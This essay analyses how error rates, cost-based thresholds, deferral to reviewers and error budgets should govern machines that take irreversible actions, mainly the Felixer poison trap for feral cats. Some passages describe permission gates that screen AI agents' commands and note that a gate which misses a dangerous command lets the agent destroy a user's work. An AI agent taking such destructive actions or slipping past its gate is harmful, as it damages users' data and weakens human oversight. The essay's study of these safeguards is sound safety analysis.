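# How error rates should govern autonomous systems that take irreversible physical actions

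## What it means to act irreversibly on a classifier's output

Some machines take irreversible physical actions triggered by the output of a classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into categories. Because all classifiers make errors, whoever builds, approves or uses such a machine has to decide how many wrong actions to tolerate and whether a person must agree to each action beforehand. Somebody also has to check the test results on which those decisions rest.

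The Felixer, a poison trap for feral cats in Australia, is a small, well-documented example. When a cat walks in front of the device, lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, register its size and movement. A camera photographs the animal, and software classifies it as a cat. The device then squirts a gel onto its flank. The gel contains 8 milligrams of the poison 1080, according to the Australian guidance page *Feral cat management tool*, and the cat swallows it while grooming. The trap then resets itself.

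### The chain from sensor to aftermath

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over from a person into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For irreversible actions, it helps to divide the process more finely into sensing, classification, threshold, confirmation, action and aftermath. Errors can enter at every stage, and the remedies differ from stage to stage.

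Much of what follows about the trap comes from *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024). The team ran up to nine traps at a time over 30 months in Sturt National Park, New South Wales. Two of the authors hold shares in the company that developed the trap. They helped design the study but did not collect or analyse the Felixer data.

Sensors measure only some of an animal's features. Most of the trial's firings at non-targets were at kangaroos moving slowly on all fours, a posture that triggered both side sensors. One was at a tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm.

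Classification turns the measurements into a category, often by computing a score first. Early Felixer traps photographed the animals they detected but identified them by lidar alone. Their software picked out a "cat-like shape" moving in a "cat-like way", as the anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025) writes in *The bush turkey among the cats*. This worked well enough in the desert the makers had designed the trap for. In wetter country, koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs also fitted the description, and the trap fired at them. The makers then added an AI camera that can recognise cats.

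A threshold turns a classifier's score into a decision by setting the level of confidence at which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, uses a spam filter as its example. Suppose the filter gives one email a 99% chance of being spam and another a 51% chance. With the threshold at 50%, both go to the spam folder. Raising it to 95% sends only the first there, even though the emails and the model are the same. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

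The Felixers that classified by lidar alone had two main settings, "conservative" and "standard", which served as a threshold, although they combined several criteria (speed, angle and size) instead of using a single score. In the trial, the most common model fired at 20% of passing cats on the conservative setting and 40% on the standard one. Firings at kangaroos also rose, from 0.4% of passes to 2.3%. The comparison is rough because the settings ran at different times, as the parks service allowed only the conservative one for the first 24 months. Still, both changes are in the direction we would expect from the spam example.

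A system may have a further check between the threshold and the action. Human confirmation is a rule that a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. Deferral is the wider practice of passing an uncertain case to a person or another check instead of deciding it. The Felixer fires without human confirmation. People choose the site beforehand and decide, after a trial period in photo-only mode, whether to load the poison. The trap has one automatic veto, a Bluetooth tag that owners can put on a pet to deactivate the trap when the pet comes near, whatever the classifier's output.

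A classifier's error rate is only one part of the whole system's error rate, because the action can fail even when the classification is right. Pedler and colleagues recorded nine firings at cats wearing satellite collars, and three of those cats survived. In one case a faulty latch released the gel too slowly, and in another a software fault delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds, long enough for the gel to miss. Most of the known survivals in the main phase of the trial were due to human error, because staff had loaded too few cartridges and the mechanism made a loud noise but expelled nothing.

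Collared cats that died had stopped moving 1.5 to 7 hours after the shot, 230 to 700 metres from the trap. The same dose affects other species very differently. An average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of the animals exposed to it, whereas a bilby, a much smaller native marsupial, would need one and a half. Pedler and colleagues inferred from body weight and known tolerance that the non-target animals in their trial probably came to no harm. That inference would not hold for a dog, which 1080 readily poisons. The harm from a wrong shot therefore depends on which animal was in front of the trap, and the classifier has misidentified that animal.

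### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

A system either acts or holds back, and what it faces either is or is not a target, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts of these outcomes for a trap that 10,000 animals pass, 500 of them cats, at a strict and a loose threshold.

| Outcome | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat passes, trap fires (correct action) | 210 | 490 |
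| Cat passes, trap does not fire (missed action) | 290 | 10 |
| Other animal passes, trap fires (wrongful action) | 10 | 290 |
| Other animal passes, trap does not fire (correct restraint) | 9,490 | 9,210 |

The usual rates are fractions of these counts. The base rate is the share of everything the system encounters that is actually a target, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. It depends on where the trap is placed rather than on the trap itself, so the same trap would have a higher base rate beside a rubbish tip full of cats.

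Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the classifier labels as targets. It is 42% (210 out of 500) at the strict threshold and 98% at the loose one. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier wrongly labels as targets. It is about 0.1% (10 out of 9,500) at the strict threshold and about 3% at the loose one. Specificity is the share of non-targets that the classifier labels as non-targets. It equals one minus the false-positive rate, so it is 99.9% at the strict threshold and 97% at the loose one.

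Precision is the share of the system's actions that hit a true target. At the strict threshold, the trap fires 220 times and 210 of those shots are at cats, a precision of about 95%. At the loose threshold, it fires 780 times with a precision of about 63%, so a ranger going through the photographs of every firing would find that more than a third of the shots poisoned something else. The false-positive rate for the same trap in the same season is 3%, because it measures the risk to each non-target animal that walks past.

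Exposure is the number of times the system could act wrongly, which here is the 9,500 passes by animals other than cats. An error budget is the number of wrongful actions accepted over a stated period or number of encounters. A land manager with a budget of ten wrongful firings per 10,000 passes could use the strict threshold but not the loose one.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, would not help the manager choose a threshold, because it combines both kinds of error. The trap makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases at either threshold, so its accuracy is 97% both times, even though it poisons 10 animals by mistake at one and 290 at the other. Accuracy also makes a system look better than it is when its targets are rare. A broken trap that never fired would score 95% here, and Google gives the more extreme example of a model that always answers "negative" when only 1%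 of cases are positive, which is 99% accurate and useless. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same bias towards the larger class.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing what each animal really was, and Foody also points out that reference labels are often imperfect. In simulations, errors in those labels distorted even sensitivity and specificity, which textbooks treat as independent of the base rate. The Felixer keeps a photograph of each pass, which helps with labelling, but Pedler and colleagues still had to file 640 of 17,425 detections under "unknown animal".

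### Why the words "wrongful" and "missed" are needed

Engineers usually call the errors in the table false positives and false negatives, but which class counts as positive is a convention. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* notes that biomedical studies usually give the positive label to sick patients. "Positive" means only that whatever the classifier was built to detect appears to be present.

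The convention works for the cat trap because the classifier looks for cats and a positive result makes the trap fire. A wrongful action is therefore a false positive.

A permission gate is a check that allows or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can run commands and delete files on a user's machine. The gate's classifier looks for dangerous commands, and a positive result blocks the command. The wrongful action is therefore a false negative, where the classifier misses a dangerous command and the agent runs it, destroying somebody's work. A false positive blocks a harmless command, which is a missed action. According to Anthropic, this usually causes only a single retry, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach.

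The reversal is easy to overlook when comparing error rates from different fields. A trap with a false-positive rate of 0.1% poisons one non-target animal in a thousand. A gate with the same rate blocks one harmless command in a thousand, but the share of dangerous commands it lets through depends on its sensitivity. Raising the score at which a trap fires makes wrongful actions rarer, while raising the score at which a gate blocks makes them more common. The opportunities for wrongful action also differ, since a trap can act wrongly only on non-targets and a gate can let damage through only when the agent proposes a dangerous command.

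Here, "wrongful action" means that the system acted when it should not have, whether the classifier's error is called a false positive or a false negative. "Missed action" means that the system failed to act when it should have. If there is a gate, "the system" means the agent and the gate together.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The term "irreversible" must be narrowed to be useful. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein proposes two more useful meanings. The first concerns the value of giving something up now to keep a choice open until more is known. The second concerns losses that differ in kind from anything offered in exchange, such as the extinction of a species.

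*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. An action's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost. Substitution depends on whether people value the particular thing or only the function it served. A farmer who loses a lettuce to a weeding machine can grow another, but few owners of a poisoned dog would consider buying a new one a reversal.

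Writers on AI agents have arrived at similar scales. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an agent's action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a review that graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database was graded 7. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out a five-level vocabulary and tested recovery on files and databases. They found that recovery depended partly on whether anyone had captured the earlier state and on what had changed since. The same deletion can be easy to undo or permanent depending on whether a backup exists, so an action's reversibility is partly settled before it takes place.

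The systems in the following sections lie at different points on this scale. The cat trap and the reef robots that inject coral-eating starfish are at the far end, which is death. Farm machines kill weeds with lasers or herbicide, and a misdirected shot destroys a crop plant. Remotely operated traps capture feral pigs. A defibrillator analyses a patient's heart rhythm and delivers an electric shock, or advises a bystander to deliver it. The Patriot air-defence system launches missiles at objects that its software has classified as threats, and an error can kill an aircrew. Counter-drone weapons destroy or disable small aircraft, and the loss may be only property unless an airliner is nearby. Errors by AI agents span most of the scale, from losing a scratch file to leaking a secret, which nobody can undo.

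Actions in financial markets are among the easier ones to reverse. A trader who buys shares by mistake can sell them at the current price, so the trade can be reversed at a cost that may be small or ruinous. An automatic halt suspends trading for a time when prices move too far, and the exchange can lift it. The lost trading time is irreversible in Sunstein's broad sense, but the market can resume.

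Failing to act can also be irreversible. A Felixer that doesn't fire at a cat usually gets another chance. One cat that had broken into a fenced reserve walked past the traps six times before one fired on the seventh pass and killed it, but any native animals it ate in the meantime were lost. A later chance isn't guaranteed, though. Another cat heard the mechanism discharge without any gel and lived for at least nine more months, often near the traps, but never appeared in front of one again. With a defibrillator there may be no later chance, because a patient who needs a shock and doesn't get one can die within minutes.

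## How costs and rarity decide when a system should act

The invented cat trap made 300 errors at either threshold, so the land manager could not use accuracy to choose between them. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The manager can calculate the threshold from an estimate of that harm and the probability that the animal in front of the trap is a cat.

### The cost rule

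Let W be the cost of a wrongful action and M the cost of a missed action. Any unit works if both costs use it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives to money. Let p be the probability that the thing in front of the machine is a true target.

If the machine acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when

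(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

That fraction is the threshold, and it is 50% when the two errors are equally bad. Standard learning algorithms implicitly use 50% too, because their designers built them to maximise accuracy. The threshold rises to 99% if a wrongful action is 99 times as bad as a missed one, and falls to 1% if the reverse is true. At 1%, the machine should act even on some things that are almost certainly not targets. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

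Only the ratio of the costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. A land manager therefore doesn't need an absolute value for a dead dog, only a view on how many missed cats would be as bad. Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. W is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when there is no target, and M is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when there is one. Elkan warns that people easily measure the costs of different outcomes from different baselines. Someone who counts the wildlife a missed cat eats as a cost, and also counts saving that wildlife as a benefit of killing the cat, has counted the same animals twice and set the threshold too low.

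Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and W for H gives W / (W + M). The paper also adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it. Clinics have rarely used the original model, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

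The harm from a missed action depends heavily on whether the target will come back. Suppose a cat that is never caught would do 100 units of harm to wildlife, and poisoning somebody's dog would do 50. If the trap gets only one chance, the threshold for acting is 50/150, or 33%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the trap catches the cat on a later visit, after it has done only 2 units of harm. Most misses are then only delays, so the expected harm from missing the cat today falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, and the threshold rises to 50/61.8, or 81%.

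An air-defense crew that lets an incoming missile pass can't intercept it later. If the missile would kill 50 people, and a mistaken launch would kill an aircrew of two, the threshold for firing is 2/52, or about 4%. The crew should then fire at an object that is 96% likely to be harmless. This follows from the inputs, but the inputs need care. If only one such missile in ten would land on anybody, the expected deaths from not firing, M, fall to 5 and the threshold rises to 29%. The probability that the object is a missile, p, also has to reflect how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which illustrates the danger. With a threshold as low as 4%, a modest error in p can determine whether the crew fires on a friendly aircraft.

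### Passing the case on

Deferring to a reviewer gives the machine a third choice, at a cost d that covers the reviewer's time and the consequences of the delay. Acting has a lower expected cost than deferring when (1 − p)W < d, which means p > 1 − d/W. Refraining has a lower expected cost than deferring when pM < d, which means p < d/M. The machine should therefore act when p is above 1 − d/W, refrain when p is below d/M, and defer in between.

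If W = 100, M = 10 and d = 1, the threshold without deferral is 100/110, or 91%. With deferral, the machine acts only above 99%, refrains below 10% and defers in between. A check with a low d therefore raises the threshold for acting alone, as well as catching some errors. The middle zone exists only while d is less than WM / (W + M), about 9 here. If d is higher than that, a check is never worth making.

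Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the symmetric version, known as Chow's rule. Either error carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of c, which is less than a half. The best classifier gives a positive label when the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, gives a negative label when it is below c, and abstains in between. They point out that following the rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only knowing which side of each cut-off a case lies on. If c is 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. This helps less when W is very large, because the upper cut-off may then be 99.9%, and telling 99.9% from 99% takes a great many test cases.

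Estimated probabilities contain errors, so Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions, according to the pattern recognition paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds*. The paper proposes a separate cut-off for each class, chosen to suit the data.

The formulas also assume that the reviewer is always right and answers in time. A ranger who wrongly approves 5% of non-targets adds 0.05 × (1 − p) × W to the cost of deferring, which is half a unit in the example when p is 90%. For the missile, delay is the main problem, because if it lands while somebody is checking, deferring costs as much as holding back, plus the checker's time. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) allows for some of this. In its model, a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and the two thresholds between those choices depend on the test's reliability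 and its risks to the patient.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the idea to robots that take instructions through a language model. Its permission gate executes an instruction, asks the person about it or refuses it. Here a "target" is an instruction that is clear and safe to carry out. Derner sets the cost of executing an unsafe instruction at 20 and of refusing a clear one at 4. The cost of asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into carrying out an unsafe instruction. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, these costs imply that the robot should execute it if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse if that probability is below 40%, and ask in between.

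In tests of three small models on written instructions, the gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Its average cost per household instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that told the model the costs. Derner also cites earlier studies in which telling a language model the penalties for errors barely changed how often it abstained, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little. That is a reason to calculate the threshold outside the model. The costs are Derner's stated preferences, and another operator could choose different ones.

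### When waiting has a value of its own

Economists have studied the same problem on a larger scale. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

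*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) considers an owner deciding over two periods whether to develop or preserve a forest. Developing it now commits the owner for both periods, while preserving it leaves the choice open until the second, when the owner will know what the forest is worth. An analyst who ignores this future information picks whichever option has the higher average value, as Fisher says generations of cost-benefit analysts did, Fisher included. An owner who waits can pick the better option in each possible case, and the average value of those choices is never lower than the higher of the two averages. The difference is the option value of waiting, which doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

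The same arithmetic applies to a single decision. Suppose a reef robot is 90% sure that an animal is a coral-eating starfish. Killing a real one gains 10 units and killing anything else loses 50. The cost rule gives a threshold of 50/60, or 83%, so if the robot must decide now, it should inject, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If a look from another angle would settle what the animal is, the robot would inject only real starfish, and its expected gain would be 9 minus the cost of looking. The second look is therefore worth 5 units, which is (1 − p)W, the expected loss from the wrongful injection it prevents. The robot should look again if doing so costs less than 5 units. This is the upper cut-off for deferral in another form, so Chow's rule and the economists' argument agree.

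W should therefore not include an extra penalty for irreversibility when the calculation already includes the option to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the equivalent point about land in *Quasi-Option Value*. The option value (their "quasi-option value") results from a properly structured analysis and isn't a separate benefit to add to it. They also correct a confusion between the option value, which is never negative, and the net advantage of waiting, which can be. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action may still be right even after counting the lost options against it.

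As Fisher stresses, waiting has this value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act afterwards. If a trap has a blurred photograph of an animal that has already left, waiting will reveal nothing more about it, and a missile crew may learn a great deal too late to act. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that damage can grow during the wait. In its example, global warming, governments cannot recover money spent on control, but they also cannot reverse the warming that builds up while they gather evidence. Sunstein likewise speaks of "irreversibilities" on several sides of a decision, and missing a cat or failing to shock a patient can be one of them. When acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, the choice depends on the size and likelihood of each loss.

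The argument can reverse when acting is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They call this dependent learning, and it strengthens the case for some development now. They doubt that it is typical of environmental harm, which researchers can usually study without causing it. The Felixer has both kinds of uncertainty. Its owners can find out which animals it would fire at by running it in photo-only mode, which poisons none of them. To find out whether the gel will reach a cat's flank, they have to do some live firing, though a few traps may be enough.

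Economists have argued about how widely the result applies. It holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to take a single shot. For choices of degree, such as how many traps to put out this year, several later papers concluded that the prospect of learning often does not justify a smaller first step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that those papers mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Evidence on the size of the effect is limited and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value was small compared with ordinary questions of valuation, and a survey of 158 people about an Iowa lake in which the cost of committing early was over 75% of what they were willing to pay.

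### Rare targets

The cost rule takes p as given, and p depends on how common targets are. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen encounter is a target that the system acts on with probability bs, and a non-target that it acts on with probability (1 − b)f. Precision is the first quantity as a share of the total:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

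Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a target, the sensitivity is 95% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. A million encounters then include 1,000 targets, and the system acts on 950 of them. The other 999,000 encounters produce 4,995 wrongful actions. Only 16% of the system's 5,945 actions are correct, even though it classifies more than 99% of encounters correctly.

Raising sensitivity would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 17% even if the system caught every target. To make half of its actions right, the designers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.095%, and to make 99% of them right, to about one in 100,000. Under the cost rule, acting on every positive label at 16% precision is better than doing nothing only if a missed action does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as a wrongful one. That may be true for a missile but is very unlikely for a poison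 trap. Precision is also an average over all actions, and borderline cases are less likely than average to be real targets. A system with acceptable precision can therefore still fire at many individual animals that it should spare under the cost rule.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the problem for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, that share drops to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that the intrusion figures were assumptions, but large changes in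 sensitivity made little difference to the result. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", a form of deferral.

Because base rates vary from place to place, a probability that was correct in one place can be badly wrong in another. Elkan gives a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a target divided by the probability of a non-target. The correction multiplies the classifier's odds by the odds of a target in the new place, then divides by the odds of a target in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and other animals gives an animal a 95% chance of being a cat, or odds of 19 to 1. If cats make up 5% of the animals at the site, the odds of a cat there are 1 to 19, so the corrected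 odds are even, a 50% chance. If one animal in 1,000 at the site is a cat, the corrected chance is about 2%.

A trap with a 90% threshold would fire in all three cases if it used the uncorrected figure. The correction assumes that only the mix of animals has changed. If the new site also has koalas that weren't in the classifier's training data, the correction won't help, and somebody has to collect photographs there.

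### From an error budget to a false-positive rate

Precision is the fraction of a machine's actions that are correct. People who live near the machine may care more about the number of wrongful actions, which an error budget limits directly. If the machine encounters N non-targets and its false-positive rate is f, the expected number of wrongful actions is Nf. To keep that number within a budget of E, f must be at most E/N.

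Suppose 40 non-target animals pass each of 50 traps every night. That makes 50 × 40 × 365 = 730,000 passes a year, so a budget of one wrongful firing a year allows a false-positive rate of one in 730,000. If the agency buys another 50 traps and keeps the same budget, the rate has to halve, even though no individual trap has become worse. The cost rule doesn't limit the total number of wrongful firings. It permits every action that is worthwhile on its own, so wrongful actions add up as the fleet grows.

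A system that averages one wrongful firing a year can have more than one in some years. If errors occur independently, there is about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful firing in a year and a 26% chance of two or more. For a 95% chance of a year with none, an agency would need an error rate of about one in 14 million. The error budget must therefore be defined as either an average or a ceiling, with a stated limit on how often the agency may exceed it. Proving a rate this low is a separate problem, because a trial needs enough encounters to reveal such rare errors.

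Axelsson makes the same conversion in reverse, from a daily limit on false alarms to a false-positive rate. Axelsson groups the million records into 100,000 events a day, so a limit of 100 false alarms a day permits a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. But with only two real intrusions a day, about 2% of the alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention. A system can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit and still have very poor precision, so an agency may need to set a minimum precision as well.

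### Errors that repeat

Those chances relied on errors being independent, like separate rolls of a die. Errors aren't independent when a machine meets the same animals in the same places. If a classifier takes a particular dog for a cat because of the dog's size and gait, it will probably make the same mistake tomorrow.

A 1% false-positive rate for dogs can mean that every dog has a 1% chance of triggering the trap on each pass, or that the classifier always misreads one dog in 100 and never misreads the rest. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a trial that records only one pass per dog. If each dog walks past 100 times, about 63% of the dogs will trigger the trap at least once in the first case, compared with 1% in the second. The risk per dog over a season is more useful to owners than the false-positive rate, and measuring it requires following individual animals.

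Repeated checks also help much less when the errors share a cause. Suppose the trap fires only after three photographs in a row look like a cat. If each photograph of a dog had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. If the dog's shape causes the error, the same error will recur in the second and third photographs, and the rate will stay near 1%. A different sensor or a person who knows the dog is a better check than another photograph from the same camera. Felixer's pet tag is also a better check because it works regardless of the animal's appearance.

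Derner found something similar with language models. One of the gate's signals came from giving the model the same instruction ten times and counting its answers as votes. The votes were often unanimous, but a unanimous answer could still be wrong. A gate that relied on votes alone had to treat all unanimous cases the same, based on how often unanimous votes had been right before. For two of the six model configurations, such a gate never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

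Errors come in batches when the same conditions affect every animal in a scene. If a flock of 20 lambs passes a row of traps in light that confuses the classifier, the traps may fire on most of them in an afternoon. An agency that allows an average of one wrongful firing a year could have 19 years without any, then kill 20 lambs in the next year and still be within its limit. Traps that run the same software make the same mistakes, so spreading them across a region doesn't make their errors independent. To limit the size of a batch, an agency can have the traps switch off after a set number of firings in a day and stay off until somebody has looked at the photographs.

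### Whether harm can have a price

All of these calculations need a figure for W, but some people object that none exists. Sunstein quotes Ackerman and Heinzerling, critics of cost-benefit analysis, as saying that it "is hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss". In Sunstein's more careful version, some goods, such as a species or a friendship, are incommensurable with money, meaning that people don't value them and money on a single scale. On this view, adding the harm from dead dogs to the harm from missed cats misdescribes both harms.

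Choosing a threshold still gives the two harms a relative weight. Under the cost rule, a threshold of t implies that W is t / (1 − t) times M. At 99%, a wrongful action counts as much as 99 missed ones, and at 99.9% as much as 999. Moving the invented trap from the loose to the strict setting spares 280 other animals and lets 280 more cats walk away. A manager who chooses the strict setting because of the harm on each side has therefore judged a wrongful poisoning to be at least as bad as a missed cat, whether or not anyone wrote that down. Refusing to trade at all would mean an infinite W and a threshold of 100%, which no classifier reaches, so the trap would never fire. Sunstein accepts that incommensurable goods aren't infinitely valuable, that people trade them all the time, and that at least an implicit valuation is unavoidable.

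The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. An implied ratio shows what somebody accepted, perhaps without noticing, and another agency's threshold may imply a ratio ten times higher. Neither ratio is evidence of what a dog is worth. The calculation also adds up costs that fall on different parties. Djulbegovic and colleagues can let the patient choose the weight on treatment harms because the same patient may benefit from the treatment or be harmed by it. The owner of a dog that strays past a cat trap bears the cost of a wrongful action and gets little of the benefit. Someone else chose the weight, and the owner can reasonably ask who that was and what ratio they used.

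## Feral cat traps that must pass a trial before they are armed

In Australia, people who use the Felixer trap must first run it at the site in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, according to *Feral cat management tool*. If the trap wrongly identifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals as targets, they may not arm it with poison. Some states and territories require a longer trial.

### How the trap selects an animal

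The older Felixers, which supply most of the published evidence, select animals with four lidar beams arranged in a diamond. Two activation beams lie side by side at about the height of a cat's body, with one blocking beam above them and another below. As Rickards, Read and colleagues explain in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (2022), an animal counts as a target if it breaks both activation beams at once, at about the same distance from the trap, leaves the top beam clear, and blocks the bottom beam for no longer than a walking cat's legs would.

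*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) defined a target as an animal 23 to 46 cm tall and over 25 cm long, with more than 6 cm of clear space under its belly. The designers added the bottom beam to exclude koalas, wombats and possums, which can be as big as a cat but have shorter legs. The trap has still misidentified koalas and wombats as targets.

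The software also checks the animal's speed. Cats and foxes usually took 250 to 600 milliseconds to get from one activation beam to the other, while most kangaroos and wallabies were slower or faster. If anything breaks the top beam, the trap stays off for about a minute in case a tall animal is about to crouch. Newer units use these lidar beams alongside the AI camera.

The early trap needed about 150 milliseconds to identify a target and less than 40 more to fire. A cat walking at 5 km/h covers about 26 cm in that time and would be gone long before a ranger could look at the photograph and approve the shot. People therefore have to judge the trap before it is armed, by reviewing what it would have done.

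### What the photo-only trial measures

In photo-only mode, the trap runs the same targeting software as when it is armed and records which animals it would have fired at. A person then sorts the photographs and counts the mistakes. The national regulator, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority, already required two weeks of this under its research permit before it registered the trap around the end of 2022.

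Testing each trap where it will stand catches mistakes that a test of the software alone would miss. In trials by Read and colleagues, the traps wrongly selected 21 of 218 passing tammar wallabies, mostly at one spot where a rock blocked the bottom beam. Clearing the rock would probably have prevented most of those errors.

A trial's result can become outdated if the site or the software changes. In Sturt National Park, a trap on the looser setting fired at a bilby after staff had dragged the ground in front of it to look for cat tracks. The manufacturer also upgraded the software 11 times during that 30-month trial. The national guidance page doesn't mention repeating the photo-only trial after such changes.

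A photographed animal also survives to walk past again, which can distort the rates. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, tested older units in the forests of south-western Australia. On the standard setting, the traps selected 69% of passing cats in photo-only mode but only 42% when armed. The team wasn't certain why, but thought it was probably because armed traps kill the cats they select. A cat the software reliably recognises can raise the photo-only figure every night, but an armed trap will usually shoot it only once. A wallaby with an unusually cat-like walk could inflate the count of mistakes in the same way.

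### What the 0.5% is a share of

The wording of the limit is ambiguous. Operators must not arm the trap if "greater than 0.5% off-target species have been incorrectly identified as targets". This probably means a share of passes by off-target animals, which is the false-positive rate. If it meant a share of species, as it literally says, a single mistake would break the limit at any site with fewer than 200 species. It is also unclear whether operators should pool all species or apply the limit to each one. A nearby instruction refers to "off-target species thresholds", and the plural may mean that each species has its own limit. Operators must also follow the product's registered label, but the guidance page doesn't reproduce its wording.

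The trial in Sturt National Park shows that whether a trap passes can depend on which events are counted. Pedler and colleagues reported 99.93% specificity from 17,425 events. Those traps were armed, but the same arithmetic applies to a photo-only trial. The 11 wrongful firings were 0.07% of the events that didn't involve a cat or a fox, well within the 0.5% limit. Those events included 2,389 vehicles, 3,527 triggers with no obvious animal and 5,519 small rodents, most of them presumably too short to reach the activation beams. For red kangaroos alone, the rate was 0.67% (8 of 1,191 passes), which is over the limit. If the limit applied to the trap's shots instead, the trap would fail by a wide margin, because 11 of the 304 (3.6%) were at something other than a cat or a fox.

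The guidance page doesn't explain why the limit is 0.5%. For their trial in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read set a looser limit, under which fewer than 5% of non-target passes were to trigger a firing. They wanted assurance that people could use the traps safely near towns or threatened species. That is a reason to choose a low limit, but it doesn't favour 5% over 2% or 8%, and they did not weigh the harm from a wrongful shot against the harm from a missed cat. The difference between the limits matters in practice because the early traps that Read and colleagues tested wrongly selected 42 of about 1,260 non-targets, or 3.3%, which would meet the 5% limit but not the 0.5% one.

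Two weeks is also a short time to measure a rate as low as 0.5%. In the trial by Moseby and colleagues, each trap recorded about 17 non-target passes every two weeks. One mistake in 17 is 6%, so a single trap could meet the limit only by making no mistakes, and even that would be weak evidence that its true rate is below 0.5%. Twenty traps would together record about 350 passes, so they could make one mistake and still meet the limit, but not two.

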